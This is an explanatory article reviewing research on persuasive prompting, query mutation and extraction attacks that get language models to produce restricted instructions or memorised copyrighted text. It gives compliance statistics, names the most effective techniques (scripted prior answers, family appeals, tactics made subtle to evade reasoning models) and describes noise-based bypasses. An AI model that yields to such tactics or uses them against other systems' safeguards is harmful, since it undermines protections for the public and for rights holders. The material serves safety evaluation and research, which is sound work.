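# Adversarial persuasion and prompting that elicit restricted or copyrighted text from language models

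## What models withhold and what has to fail before it comes out

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to refuse some requests, including those for instructions that would help someone do serious harm and for long passages of books still under copyright. A model that refuses a plainly worded request will sometimes grant it when the user cites an expert, claims a family tie or starts with a smaller request. *Adversarial persuasion* is the use of ordinary persuasive language to overcome a refusal. Researchers study it partly to learn how reliable refusals are, and partly because the resulting text can be evidence of what a model has stored of other people's writing, an issue now before the courts.

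### How a chat model is made

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. At this stage they can remove duplicates, some copyrighted material and examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers. In the next stage, pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a person gives it. It has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or decline them.

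Both habits come from post-training. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. As part of this, they reward the model for declining unwanted requests, which is called refusal training. A *refusal* is therefore a learned response, and is more likely on some occasions than on others. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and then fulfil the identical request after a delay.

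Finally, the developer surrounds the model with other software. An input check can block the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter examines the model's answer before the user sees it. These layers are typically classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) or specialised language models (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, *Guarding the Guardrails*, 2025). Many developers also place a standing instruction, the *system prompt*, ahead of every conversation. The system prompt for DBRX, a 2024 model, forbids song lyrics, poems and news articles and instructs the model to refer users to a website or a store (reproduced in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, 2025). A system prompt works only if the model follows it, so a user who can talk the model out of a refusal may also be able to talk it out of the system prompt. A separate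 classifier does not depend on the model following instructions, though it has other weaknesses.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, show the division between a model and the system around it. The two products have the same weights, according to the system card, the technical document published with them. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5 at launch, while Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers that trigger on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, a different Claude model answers; the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Two customers can therefore send the same message to the same weights and get different text back.

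Developers deliberately stack these layers so that if one fails, another may still limit the damage. The *International AI Safety Report*, in its November 2025 update, calls this strategy by its usual name, defence-in-depth. A *safeguard* is any of these layers, including refusal training. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

### Restricted text and protected text

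*Restricted text* is text that developers train a model to withhold because of what it would help someone do. *Protected text* is wording from a work still under copyright. A user who asks for either may get the same refusal, but the model has to produce them in different ways.

Restricted text can be new, because a model with enough knowledge of chemistry can put together a procedure that no single document in its training data contains. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 for biological risks gave results consistent with "significant cross-domain synthesis", meaning the ability to combine knowledge from separate fields. Removing one dangerous document from the training data therefore may not remove the ability to write something equivalent. There is also no single correct wording to look for, since two answers with hardly a phrase in common may be equally harmful. A fluent, confident answer may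 also be wrong.

Protected text has a specific wording, so a model can reproduce a long stretch of it only through *memorisation*, the storage of specific training text in the model's weights. Researchers can't read the text directly from the weights, so they test for memorisation by *extraction*, which means trying to get the model to output the text verbatim or nearly so. The standard test, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, uses a passage of 100 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word; 50 tokens make about 38 English words.) The researcher supplies the first half and counts a success if the model returns the second half exactly. This works well on base models, but chatbots tend not to continue a passage they are given, so a chatbot can fail the test even if it has memorised the text.

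Models memorise some books heavily and others hardly at all. If a model has barely memorised a book, it can produce little more than an imitation of it, even when it doesn't refuse the request. Researchers have recovered entire copyrighted books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download). But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) also reports low extraction rates for many other books. For *Fantastic Voyage*, the rate was zero in thirteen of fourteen models and 0.08% in the other. For *Enlightenment Now*, it ranged from 0.59% to 5.46%, depending on the model.

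As a check on this, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, alongside older books. The training data of all four models they tested ended well before that date. They could not get even the first short continuation of the novel from any model.

A model must have memorised protected text to reproduce it, with two exceptions. The first is a short phrase that matches a book by chance, which is why Ahmed and colleagues count only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The second is text already in the conversation, because the user pasted it there or a search tool fetched it. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave six models excerpts from books, scripts, news articles and software manuals, often with a copyright notice attached. When they asked the models to repeat or extract the material, the replies scored between 50% and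 86% on a measure of shared wording. Those models are old, and the test measured copying from the prompt rather than what the weights contain.

### Three conditions for a leak

For withheld text to reach a user, the model has to go along with the request, it has to get the text right, and the text has to get past the filter. In the notation of probability, where the upright bar means "given that":

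P(leak) = P(compliance) × P(accurate recall | compliance) × P(passes the filter | compliance and accurate recall)

Compliance here means that the request gets past any input check and the model tries to produce what the user asked for. For restricted text, "accurate recall" means "a correct answer", since there may be no original to recall. The equation is the chain rule for joint events, so it holds for any probabilities. It separates three failures that look much the same to a user who didn't get the text.

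Ahmed and colleagues encountered failures of compliance, failures of recall and output filtering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first failed to comply, refusing to continue the opening of a copyrighted book. After the researchers got GPT-4.1 to cooperate on *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote at length using the novel's characters and plot elements, but its recall failed, and no passage was close enough to the book's text to count as a match. A reader without the novel to hand could easily have mistaken the output for the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied from the start, but in early trials a filter blocked its output, and the interface began to return empty responses with a link to documentation about guardrails against reciting copyrighted material.

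The numbers in the following table are invented. They concern a single attempt to get one passage from a book.

| Case | Compliance | Accurate recall | Passes the filter | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-memorised book, plain request | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Well-memorised book, persuasive request | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Barely memorised book, persuasive request | 60% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.03% |
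| Well-memorised book, persuasive request, stricter filter | 60% | 40% | 5% | 1.2% |

In this example, persuasion makes a leak six times as likely, entirely by making the model more likely to comply. If the model complied every time, the chance of a leak from the well-memorised book would be 40% × 50%, or 20%, and more persuasion could not raise it. A persuasive request under the stricter filter is less likely to produce a leak than a plain request under the weaker one.

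Real persuasion probably acts mainly on compliance, because refusal training ties the model's response to how a request looks, and persuasion changes how it looks. Claiming to be a professor does not change what the model has memorized, and it does not affect an output filter that compares answers with known books and ignores the question. But persuasion may also affect measured accuracy. A persuasive prompt that sets a scene may lead the model to invent prose where it would otherwise have recited the text. Also, if a model used to attempt only a famous first page and persuasion gets it to attempt obscure middle chapters as well, its average accuracy will fall even though its memory has not changed.

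The experiments do not all measure the same part of the equation. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked models how to make regulated drugs and graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, based on how much specific detail it gave. Persuasion raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. This scale does not measure whether the chemistry would work. Studies of copyrighted text usually compare the output with the book, so their scores combine compliance, recall and filtering, and a low score by itself does not show which of them caused it.

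### Persuasion and prompts made of noise

Persuasive prompts are sentences that one person might say to another. They may offer evidence, cite an authority, appeal to pity or hint at a deadline, and they may be dishonest, as when a user falsely claims to have a medical licence. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 such techniques and contrasts them with the jailbreaks that then dominated research. In one well-known example of those jailbreaks, from 2023, a program adds a string of gibberish to the end of a request and adjusts it one group of characters at a time, using the model's internal calculations. When the string works, it does so because of how the model processes it.

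A simpler, related method is to add random misspellings, swap letters and shuffle words. It takes repeated attempts but no access to the model's internals, and Ahmed and colleagues used it to get past the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The extraction of whole books from deployed models is therefore not evidence about persuasion, though it is relevant to how much text persuasion could release if it made models equally cooperative.

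The difference also matters for defence. A filter for strange-looking input can catch a gibberish suffix, but a polite message from someone claiming to be a colleague looks like thousands of honest ones. Blocking all similar messages would also block real colleagues.

Role play and persuasion mix in practice, although Zeng and colleagues treat role play as a separate, more mechanical trick, and Giarrusso and colleagues also put the two in different families. Several of Meincke and colleagues' test prompts place the persuasive element inside a small imagined scene. The matched control prompts contain much the same scene without that element, so the comparison still isolates the persuasion.

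### What the attacker has

In most of this research, the attacker is an ordinary customer who uses a chat window or programming interface and sees only the text the model returns. Researchers call this *black-box* access. The customer cannot inspect the model's weights or training data, and usually cannot see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A programming interface gives slightly more control than a chat window, such as a limit on reply length, and makes it easy to send a request many times. Someone trying to extract a book's text may also have its opening lines, which are easy to get from a published copy.

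Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and choose how it selects each word. Researchers used this control to reproduce a whole *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B. The filter's factor in the equation is then 100%. Black-box attacks assume less access to the model, and persuasion takes less skill than almost any other black-box attack.

### Where the idea came from

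The psychology of persuasion is much older than chatbots. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's "Compliance without pressure" described what they called the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Robert Cialdini later organised this kind of research into a set of principles, now seven, in his book *Influence*: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (pointing to what others do) and unity (the sense of belonging to the same group). Foot-in-the-door is an instance of commitment.

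Chatbot users were trying persuasion before researchers studied it. Zeng and colleagues cite the "grandma exploit", an emotional appeal that a Reddit user had shared, as an example that the technical literature of 2023 did not account for. They drew on psychology, sociology and marketing to make the trial and error systematic. Other researchers tested the foot-in-the-door technique on language models in the same year. *Profiling LLM's Copyright Infringement Risks under Adversarial Persuasive Prompting* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from dangerous instructions to the opening words of novels. In 2026, Meincke and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion on three newer models that reason before they answer.

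## How persuasive wording changes compliance

### Forty techniques and a rewriting model

Much of the research on persuading chatbots builds on a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, which sorts 40 persuasion techniques into 13 broad strategies. Some techniques rely on the source of a message, such as an expert's endorsement, others on its content, such as evidence or a logical argument, and others on what the listener's group considers normal. Zeng and colleagues labelled a technique unethical if it leaves the listener worse off, which covers threats and false promises but not compliments or storytelling. The taxonomy defines each technique and gives a harmless example, such as persuading someone to quit smoking.

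The researchers then trained a language model to rewrite a plain request using a named technique. Their first experiment began with 42 requests, three for each of the 14 kinds of misuse listed in OpenAI's policies. The model wrote 20 versions of each request for each of 40 techniques, and the researchers sent all 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 graded each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but persuasive versions succeeded in all 14 categories.

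Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of misuse, while threats had little effect. The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeals were very effective at eliciting unlicensed legal advice but less effective for political campaigning. Appeals to negative emotions worked better for campaigning than for legal advice.

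In a second experiment, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tried the 40 techniques on each until one succeeded. If none did, they went through the list again, for up to ten passes in total. After three passes, they had succeeded with 68% of the requests on Llama 2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. After ten, the figures were 92%, 94% and 92%. On Claude 1 and Claude 2, three passes produced no successes.

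All five models date from 2023, and newer ones have since replaced them. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied sooner than the weaker GPT-3.5, and suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. Later results mostly suggest that more capable models are harder to persuade.

### Persuasion, rewording and repetition

The experiments showed that a determined user with a model that rewrites prompts could get past many of the refusals that language models gave in 2023. They are weaker evidence about the effect of persuasion, because the persuasive prompts also differed from the plain ones in other ways.

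Zeng and colleagues made up to 400 attempts at each request, using 40 techniques over ten passes, and counted the request as successful if any attempt worked. Some requests might have succeeded in 400 attempts without any persuasion. The study also didn't test neutral paraphrases that reworded the requests just as heavily without arguing for them. When the researchers had another model reduce the prompts to their core requests, most of the refusals returned, but this would happen whether persuasion or rewording had caused the model to comply.

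Rewriting can also change what the user is asking for. One of the published prompts makes an emotional appeal about a dangerous subject and then requests only a high-level description. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested this kind of change on 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that recent models refused on some attempts and granted on others. After a rewrite that asked for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. A persuasive prompt that also asks for less may therefore succeed because of the smaller request rather than the persuasive wording.

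Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, retested the approach on three small open-weight models. They used the same 50 requests but only five techniques and a different rewriting model. According to one automated judge, persuasion succeeded with 22% of the requests on Llama 2, 36% on Qwen3-8B and 100% on Vicuna, compared with 0%, 0% and 24% for plain requests. The average for persuasion, 52.7%, was the highest of the eight kinds of jailbreak they compared, but it was only 6.7% under a second judge. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) reports that five of Zeng and colleagues' techniques performed consistently poorly on models with stronger safeguards.

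### A controlled test on three reasoning models

To separate the effect of persuasion from that of rewording, an experiment needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the persuasive element. Meincke and colleagues used such pairs in a 2026 study of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model set to reason before answering.

Every conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers started from US federal lists, grouped the candidates by type of drug, and ran a pilot to measure how often the models answered without persuasion. From each group, they then drew one substance that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained how to make. This made an effect easier to detect, but it limits the results to borderline requests. Persuasion may have no effect on requests that a model always refuses.

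For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, a famous expert asks the question in one version and a stranger asks it in the other. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions, or 126,000 in total.

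A language model graded the replies. It counted a reply as partial compliance if it named ingredients but left out key details, such as quantities or temperatures, and as full compliance if it gave a substantive procedure that included them. Human raters checked a sample of 70 conversations, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news article that draws on an interview with the researchers. Their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. That is good agreement, but the model could still have misgraded a fair number of replies. If it was equally error-prone in both conditions, its mistakes would make the effect of persuasion look smaller than it was.

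Overall compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. According to Dolan, these rates include partial compliance, so some of the additional answers may have lacked the details that a chemist would need.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive | Rise (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
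| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |

All seven effects are statistically significant. The increases total 110 points, and commitment and unity account for 58 of them. The other five principles average about 10 points each.

The odds ratios, calculated here from the published percentages, make it easier to compare effects that start from different baselines. The odds of compliance are the chance that a model complies divided by the chance that it doesn't. Overall, the odds were 35.3/64.7, or about 0.55, with the control prompts and 51.3/48.7, or about 1.05, with the persuasive ones, which gives an odds ratio of 1.9. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported that the odds more than doubled, which is slightly too high.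 Most readers will take "odds" to mean the probability of compliance, which rose by a factor of 1.45.

Each percentage in the table comes from 9,000 conversations, so chance could shift these differences by only a point or two. Wording is a much larger source of uncertainty, because the researchers wrote one pair of prompts per principle. Repeating a prompt thousands of times can't show how well a different appeal to the same principle would have worked.

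### The larger effect in 2025

A year earlier, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, a small model that answers without a separate reasoning step. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, an odds ratio of about 5.

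Some effects were much larger or smaller than the average. For the drug request, citing an authority raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%. Praise had no effect on the same request because the model already complied with that test's control prompt 99.9% of the time. When the researchers tested three more insults and two more drugs, the average rise was 28 percentage points, compared with 39 in the original test. Commitment was still the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed.

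The researchers also ran a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. In 12 of 49 combinations of request and principle, the model complied every time with the control prompt, so persuasion could not raise compliance. In another 10, it never complied with either version. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If the other 22 combinations count as zero, the average rise across all 49 was less than 6 percentage points. This is the main reason to doubt the early idea that stronger models are easier to persuade, although the pilot compares only two models.

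Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2026 partly to the choice of models and partly to the insult request in the 2025 study, which was easier than any request in the new one. The insult can't account for much of the difference, because in 2025 persuasion raised compliance with the drug request by 38 points, almost as much as the 39 points for the insult. The researchers also changed the substances, prompts and grading scale between the studies, so the fall from 39 points to 16 doesn't cleanly measure how much models have improved.

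### What the control prompts reveal

The control prompts in the 2026 study were not meant to persuade, and the researchers used all of them with the same models and substances. But compliance ranged from 19% with the control for liking to 57% with the control for social proof. That 38-point spread is slightly wider than the effect of the strongest principle. The spread was much wider in 2025, when GPT-4o mini explained how to make the same drug between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the control prompt.

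In the published example, the control for commitment consists of the question alone, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower rates, ranging from 26% to 45%. On average, then, asking plainly worked better than using any of those four prompts.

This doesn't undermine the controlled comparisons, in which a request from a relative succeeded more often than the same request from a stranger. But the invented scenes around the requests seem to have made the models more cautious, perhaps because they looked like attempts to get around a refusal, and the persuasive element only partly offset this effect. Research on persuasion as a practical threat should therefore include a plain request as a second control. Jordan similarly recommends that researchers studying requests made in sequence measure any effect against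 the request made directly in a new conversation.

Some of the prompts being compared also differ only slightly. Both reciprocity prompts offer the model a favour, and they differ in how much effort the favour supposedly took. The 7-point rise is the effect of claiming more effort. The study doesn't measure the effect of offering a favour compared with offering none.

Commitment has a different problem, because its persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the user asks for something milder and receives a full answer. Jordan describes this earlier compliance as scripted. The prompt therefore already contains a complete answer of the kind the user wants, with the right format and level of detail, before the model replies to the real request. In people, a wish to be consistent may explain the foot-in-the-door effect, but a language model may simply continue the pattern. The experiment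 can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Two other findings suggest that the earlier answer accounts for much of commitment's effect. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested the same seven principles in single messages, so its commitment prompts appealed to consistency but included no earlier answer. Commitment ranked fifth or sixth out of seven on every model tested. Jordan found that an earlier exchange is not enough by itself. When a model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the next request fell on all nine models, by an estimated 17.8 points overall. Those requests were for blunt opinions about institutions, so the result may not hold for chemistry. A direct test would compare two earlier answers of equal length, one resembling the answer the user wants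 and the other unrelated to it.

The six principles other than commitment raised compliance by about 12 points on average, so the general finding that persuasive wording increases compliance holds without it. The claim that commitment is the most powerful form of persuasion does depend on the commitment result, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the size of each effect varied substantially with how they worded the principle.

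### Which principles move which models

The 2026 study tested seven persuasion principles on three models. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 comparisons, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases varied widely. For one of the substances, an appeal to family raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, whereas the average increase for appeals to unity was 22 points. The Claude models of 2023 had resisted every attempt in Zeng and colleagues' three passes, so a company's earlier success against persuasion does not reliably predict how its later models will respond.

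Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam compared seven persuasion principles directly. They had a model without refusal training rewrite each of 520 AdvBench requests once per principle, then sent the results to six open-weight models. They ranked the principles by the average score that an automated evaluator gave the replies for harmful information.

| Model | Plain request succeeds | At least one of seven persuasive versions succeeds | Strongest principle | Weakest principle |
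|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | Scarcity | Authority |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | Authority | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | Unity | Reciprocity |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | Authority | Reciprocity |

The success rates exaggerate the effect of persuasion, because the plain request was tried once and the persuasive versions were tried seven times in total. Seven independent tries at the plain request could have raised Vicuna's rate to as much as 78%, more than persuasion achieved. Repetition could also have matched or beaten persuasion on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but not on the other three models. Phi-4, for instance, could have reached only about 5% through repetition, compared with 29.4% through persuasion.

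The rankings don't have this flaw, since each principle had one version of each request. They differ between models. Authority is the strongest principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the weakest on Llama 3, while scarcity ranks first on three models and sixth on Phi-4. However, a single model wrote all the prompts. If it wrote good appeals to scarcity and poor appeals to reciprocity, that would affect the ranking on every model, and may be why reciprocity comes last on five of the six. The differences between models are harder to explain by prompt quality, because all six received the same prompts, but another set of prompts might still produce a different order for the same model.

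In the door-in-the-face technique, the reverse of foot-in-the-door, the persuader makes a large request, waits for the refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In a 1970s field experiment, it raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50%, although later reviews found a much smaller average effect. Zeng and colleagues include the technique in their taxonomy, but they put both requests in a single message, so the model could not refuse the first before receiving the second.

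Jordan had nine recent models refuse a large request before receiving a smaller one. The requests were for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. After the refusal, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5. It fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 58.8% to 43.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, and from 29.8% to 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had responded strongly to an appeal to family.

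Four of Anthropic's five models became more compliant, while none of the four models from OpenAI and Google showed a statistically significant increase. This split did not follow model size. GPT-5 mini's 5-point rise could have been chance, even though commitment had raised compliance by 33 points on the same version of the model in the Wharton study.

Part of the explanation is that models respond differently to a refusal already in the conversation. When Jordan put a refused request on an unrelated topic first, compliance with the next request rose on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and fell significantly on five other models. Zeng and colleagues began a new conversation for each attempt, which left open whether earlier refusals would make a model more resistant.

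The gains did not extend to more dangerous requests. Jordan repeated the test on six models, using requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as a procedure or a script. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. Persuasion that gets a model to give an opinion it would otherwise withhold may not get it to give instructions.

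### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before replying, so it can examine the request first. In the 2026 Wharton study, this text sometimes identified the persuasion tactic. After a compliment, one model wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up". The models were still susceptible overall, and even liking, the principle behind that compliment, raised average compliance from 19% to 26%.

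Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic. They therefore made their prompts subtler for the newer models, in one case hiding the time pressure among routine details. The average rise of 16 points comes from prompts designed to escape notice. Obvious flattery or an obvious deadline might have had less effect, or even reduced compliance. The researchers used standard prompts on all three models, so an attacker who kept adjusting the wording for one model might have done better.

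It is unclear how much the reasoning helped, because the models reasoned in every conversation and the study did not test them answering immediately. The models were also newer than GPT-4o mini and had different refusal training, either of which could explain a smaller effect.

The same two researchers told Dolan that models became more compliant when they read that a survey of people favoured the request, but that a survey of AIs made no difference. Other work suggests that appeals to what AIs do may sometimes help. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one advanced model spend five turns trying to persuade others to write essays they refused when asked directly. Its arguments in successful conversations included the claim that other AI systems handle such requests, but it combined several arguments, so the result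 doesn't show whether that one made a difference.

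## Rewriting requests automatically and adding examples

A researcher who writes persuasive prompts by hand can try only a few wordings of each technique. In *query mutation*, a program, usually a second language model, rewrites one request into many variants meant to preserve its content. This makes large tests practical, but the program may change more than the request's tone, and the researcher then has to work out which change affected the tested model's response.

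### The procedure step by step

Long and colleagues formally describe the procedure, which they applied to requests for the openings of novels. It starts with a request, q. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one request can produce many different answers. Pθ(q) is the probability distribution over those answers, where θ denotes the weights of the target model, whose refusals the researchers are testing.

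A template, t, describes one persuasion technique. A second model, with weights θm, uses the template to rewrite the request, q. The resulting set of variants is Qθm(q | t), and qm is any one of them. Long and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriting model, with six requests for each book and 14 templates, one per technique.

An *intent check*, φ, then discards variants that no longer ask for the same thing. For this step, the researchers showed GPT-4o the original request, the variant and a description, and asked whether the two requests had the same intention. They sent the surviving variants to the target model and compared the answers with its answers to the original request:

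q → Qθm(q | t) → φ(Qθm(q | t)) → Pθ(qm)

Researchers estimate Pθ(q) and Pθ(qm) from samples. Long and colleagues drew 60 answers per query.

The weights θ stay the same, so any real difference between Pθ(q) and Pθ(qm) must come from the changes the rewriting model made to the request. These include changes to its length, its vocabulary and sometimes the task itself.

### Why the intent check changes the result

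Suppose a user asks a model to quote the opening sentence of a museum's visitor leaflet, and the model quotes it 40% of the time and otherwise declines. A rewriting model then produces ten variants of the request that cite an expert. Six still ask for the exact sentence, but four ask for a summary instead, which the model always provides. Suppose also that citing an expert has no effect on this model.

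The researcher records the compliance rate and an *overlap score*, which measures how much of an output's wording matches a reference text. In this invented case, a quotation scores 0.9, a summary 0.25 and a refusal 0.1.

| Measure | Original request | All ten variants | Six variants that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Average overlap score | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

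Four of the ten prompt variants ask for a summary, so they cannot test whether a model will quote. Without the check, these four make it falsely appear that persuasion raises compliance by 24 points and reduces copying. Discarding them raises the average overlap score from 0.35 to 0.42, though the remaining six prompts are no more persuasive than before.

In general, if a share k of the variants passes the check, the check changes the average by

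(1 − k) × (average for variants that pass − average for variants that fail)

Variants that fail the check usually have a lower average overlap score than those that pass, so removing them raises the average. Removing them tends to lower compliance rates, because models comply more readily with a request that has lost its objectionable part.

Long and colleagues conclude that the intent check increases the copyright risk of persuasive requests. The arithmetic suggests that at least part of the increase came simply from removing prompts that were no longer requests for the book's text. The check would still be useful to someone trying to extract a book, since it avoids wasted attempts.

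The check also makes errors, and Long and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o's decisions agreed with those of human readers. If one technique's rewrites drift from the original requests more often than another's, the variants that pass the check may come from different mixtures of those requests, which makes a comparison between techniques less fair.

Jordan faced a similar problem in experiments that followed a large request with a smaller one, because the models did not always refuse the large request as planned. The main results include every conversation, and a separate analysis includes only those with a refusal. For Opus 5, compliance rose by 36.5 points in the main results and 33.7 points in the separate analysis. Researchers who use an intent check could likewise report results with and without the check, along with the number of variants they discarded for each technique.

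### Mutation as a testing tool

Query mutation can also test whether a model behaves as its developer claims. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) extracted 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged that prompts could test 29 of them. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't reproduce.

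The researchers took 97 requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and altered them with seven operators, which are rules for changing a sentence. None of the operators adds an argument for complying. A program repeatedly picked a request at random, applied an operator and put the result back in the pool, so some variants went through several changes. Automatic checks rejected variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, almost identical to the original or too far from it in meaning. The researchers then selected 1,836 variants and sent them to both models.

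Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three automatic classifiers, deciding by majority vote, judged that a model had refused the original but complied with a variant in 312 cases. Three researchers then read all 312 and found that 88 variants kept the original's harmful intent, 159 did not, and 65 were unclear or left the researchers divided. The variant kept the harmful intent and the model actually complied in only 19 cases.

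| Operator | Variants tested | Flagged by classifiers | Confirmed by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the whole request | 1,143 | 95 | 8 |
| Substitute similar words | 965 | 50 | 4 |
| Swap the group of people named | 591 | 100 | 3 |
| Add an adjective or adverb | 446 | 32 | 3 |
| Delete an adjective or adverb | 226 | 33 | 1 |
| Change first person to third, or the reverse (two operators) | 46 | 2 | 0 |

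The table combines both models, counts only variants of requests that the model had refused, and credits each variant to the last operator applied. Its 19 confirmed cases are too few to show which operator works best. The automatic count alone would have been misleading. By that count, swapping the group of people looks like the most productive operator, with 100 flagged cases, but the readers confirmed only three.

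The confirmed failures came from only 11 of 167 combinations of model and original request, but they contradicted six of the nine system-card claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed them in all five runs when a variant of the request named a different group.

Only 28.2% of the variants that the classifiers flagged kept the original intent, compared with 89.3% of a sample of 150 drawn from the whole set. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate, calculated for this report, that the classifiers flagged about 3% of the variants that clearly kept their intent and about 60% of the rest. Although few variants drifted from the original intent, they produced most of the apparent successes, so checking intent sharply lowers the measured effect of mutation in this experiment.

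The automatic similarity check did not prevent this. Except for the identity swaps, every selected variant had passed a strict threshold for similarity in meaning. The similarity score may barely change when a program deletes one adjective, even if that adjective made the request harmful. Human reading is slower and also has limits. The three readers agreed only moderately, and they read only the flagged cases, so they would have missed any compliance that the classifiers had labelled as refusal.

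### Persuasion, paraphrase and noise

Mutations fall into three broad types. Persuasive rewriting adds a reason to comply. Neutral paraphrase changes the wording and sentence structure without adding a reason. Random changes alter spelling or layout but leave the request readable.

*SORRY-Bench* rewrote the same 440 requests in different ways, so the effects can be roughly compared. Misspellings changed compliance by −2 to +12 percentage points across the eight models tested this way, and turning commands into questions changed it by −13 to +2 points. The five persuasion techniques had much larger effects on most models, and raised GPT-4o's compliance by 52 to 65 points from a baseline of 30%.

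Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the families ranked in the same order on a newer one. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested 403 of the requests on Qwen3.5-27B. The model complied with 17.1% of the unaltered requests and with 30.8% to 59.3% of the persuasive versions, depending on the technique. Logical appeals worked best. Slang raised compliance only to 21.8%, and role play lowered it slightly to 16.1%.

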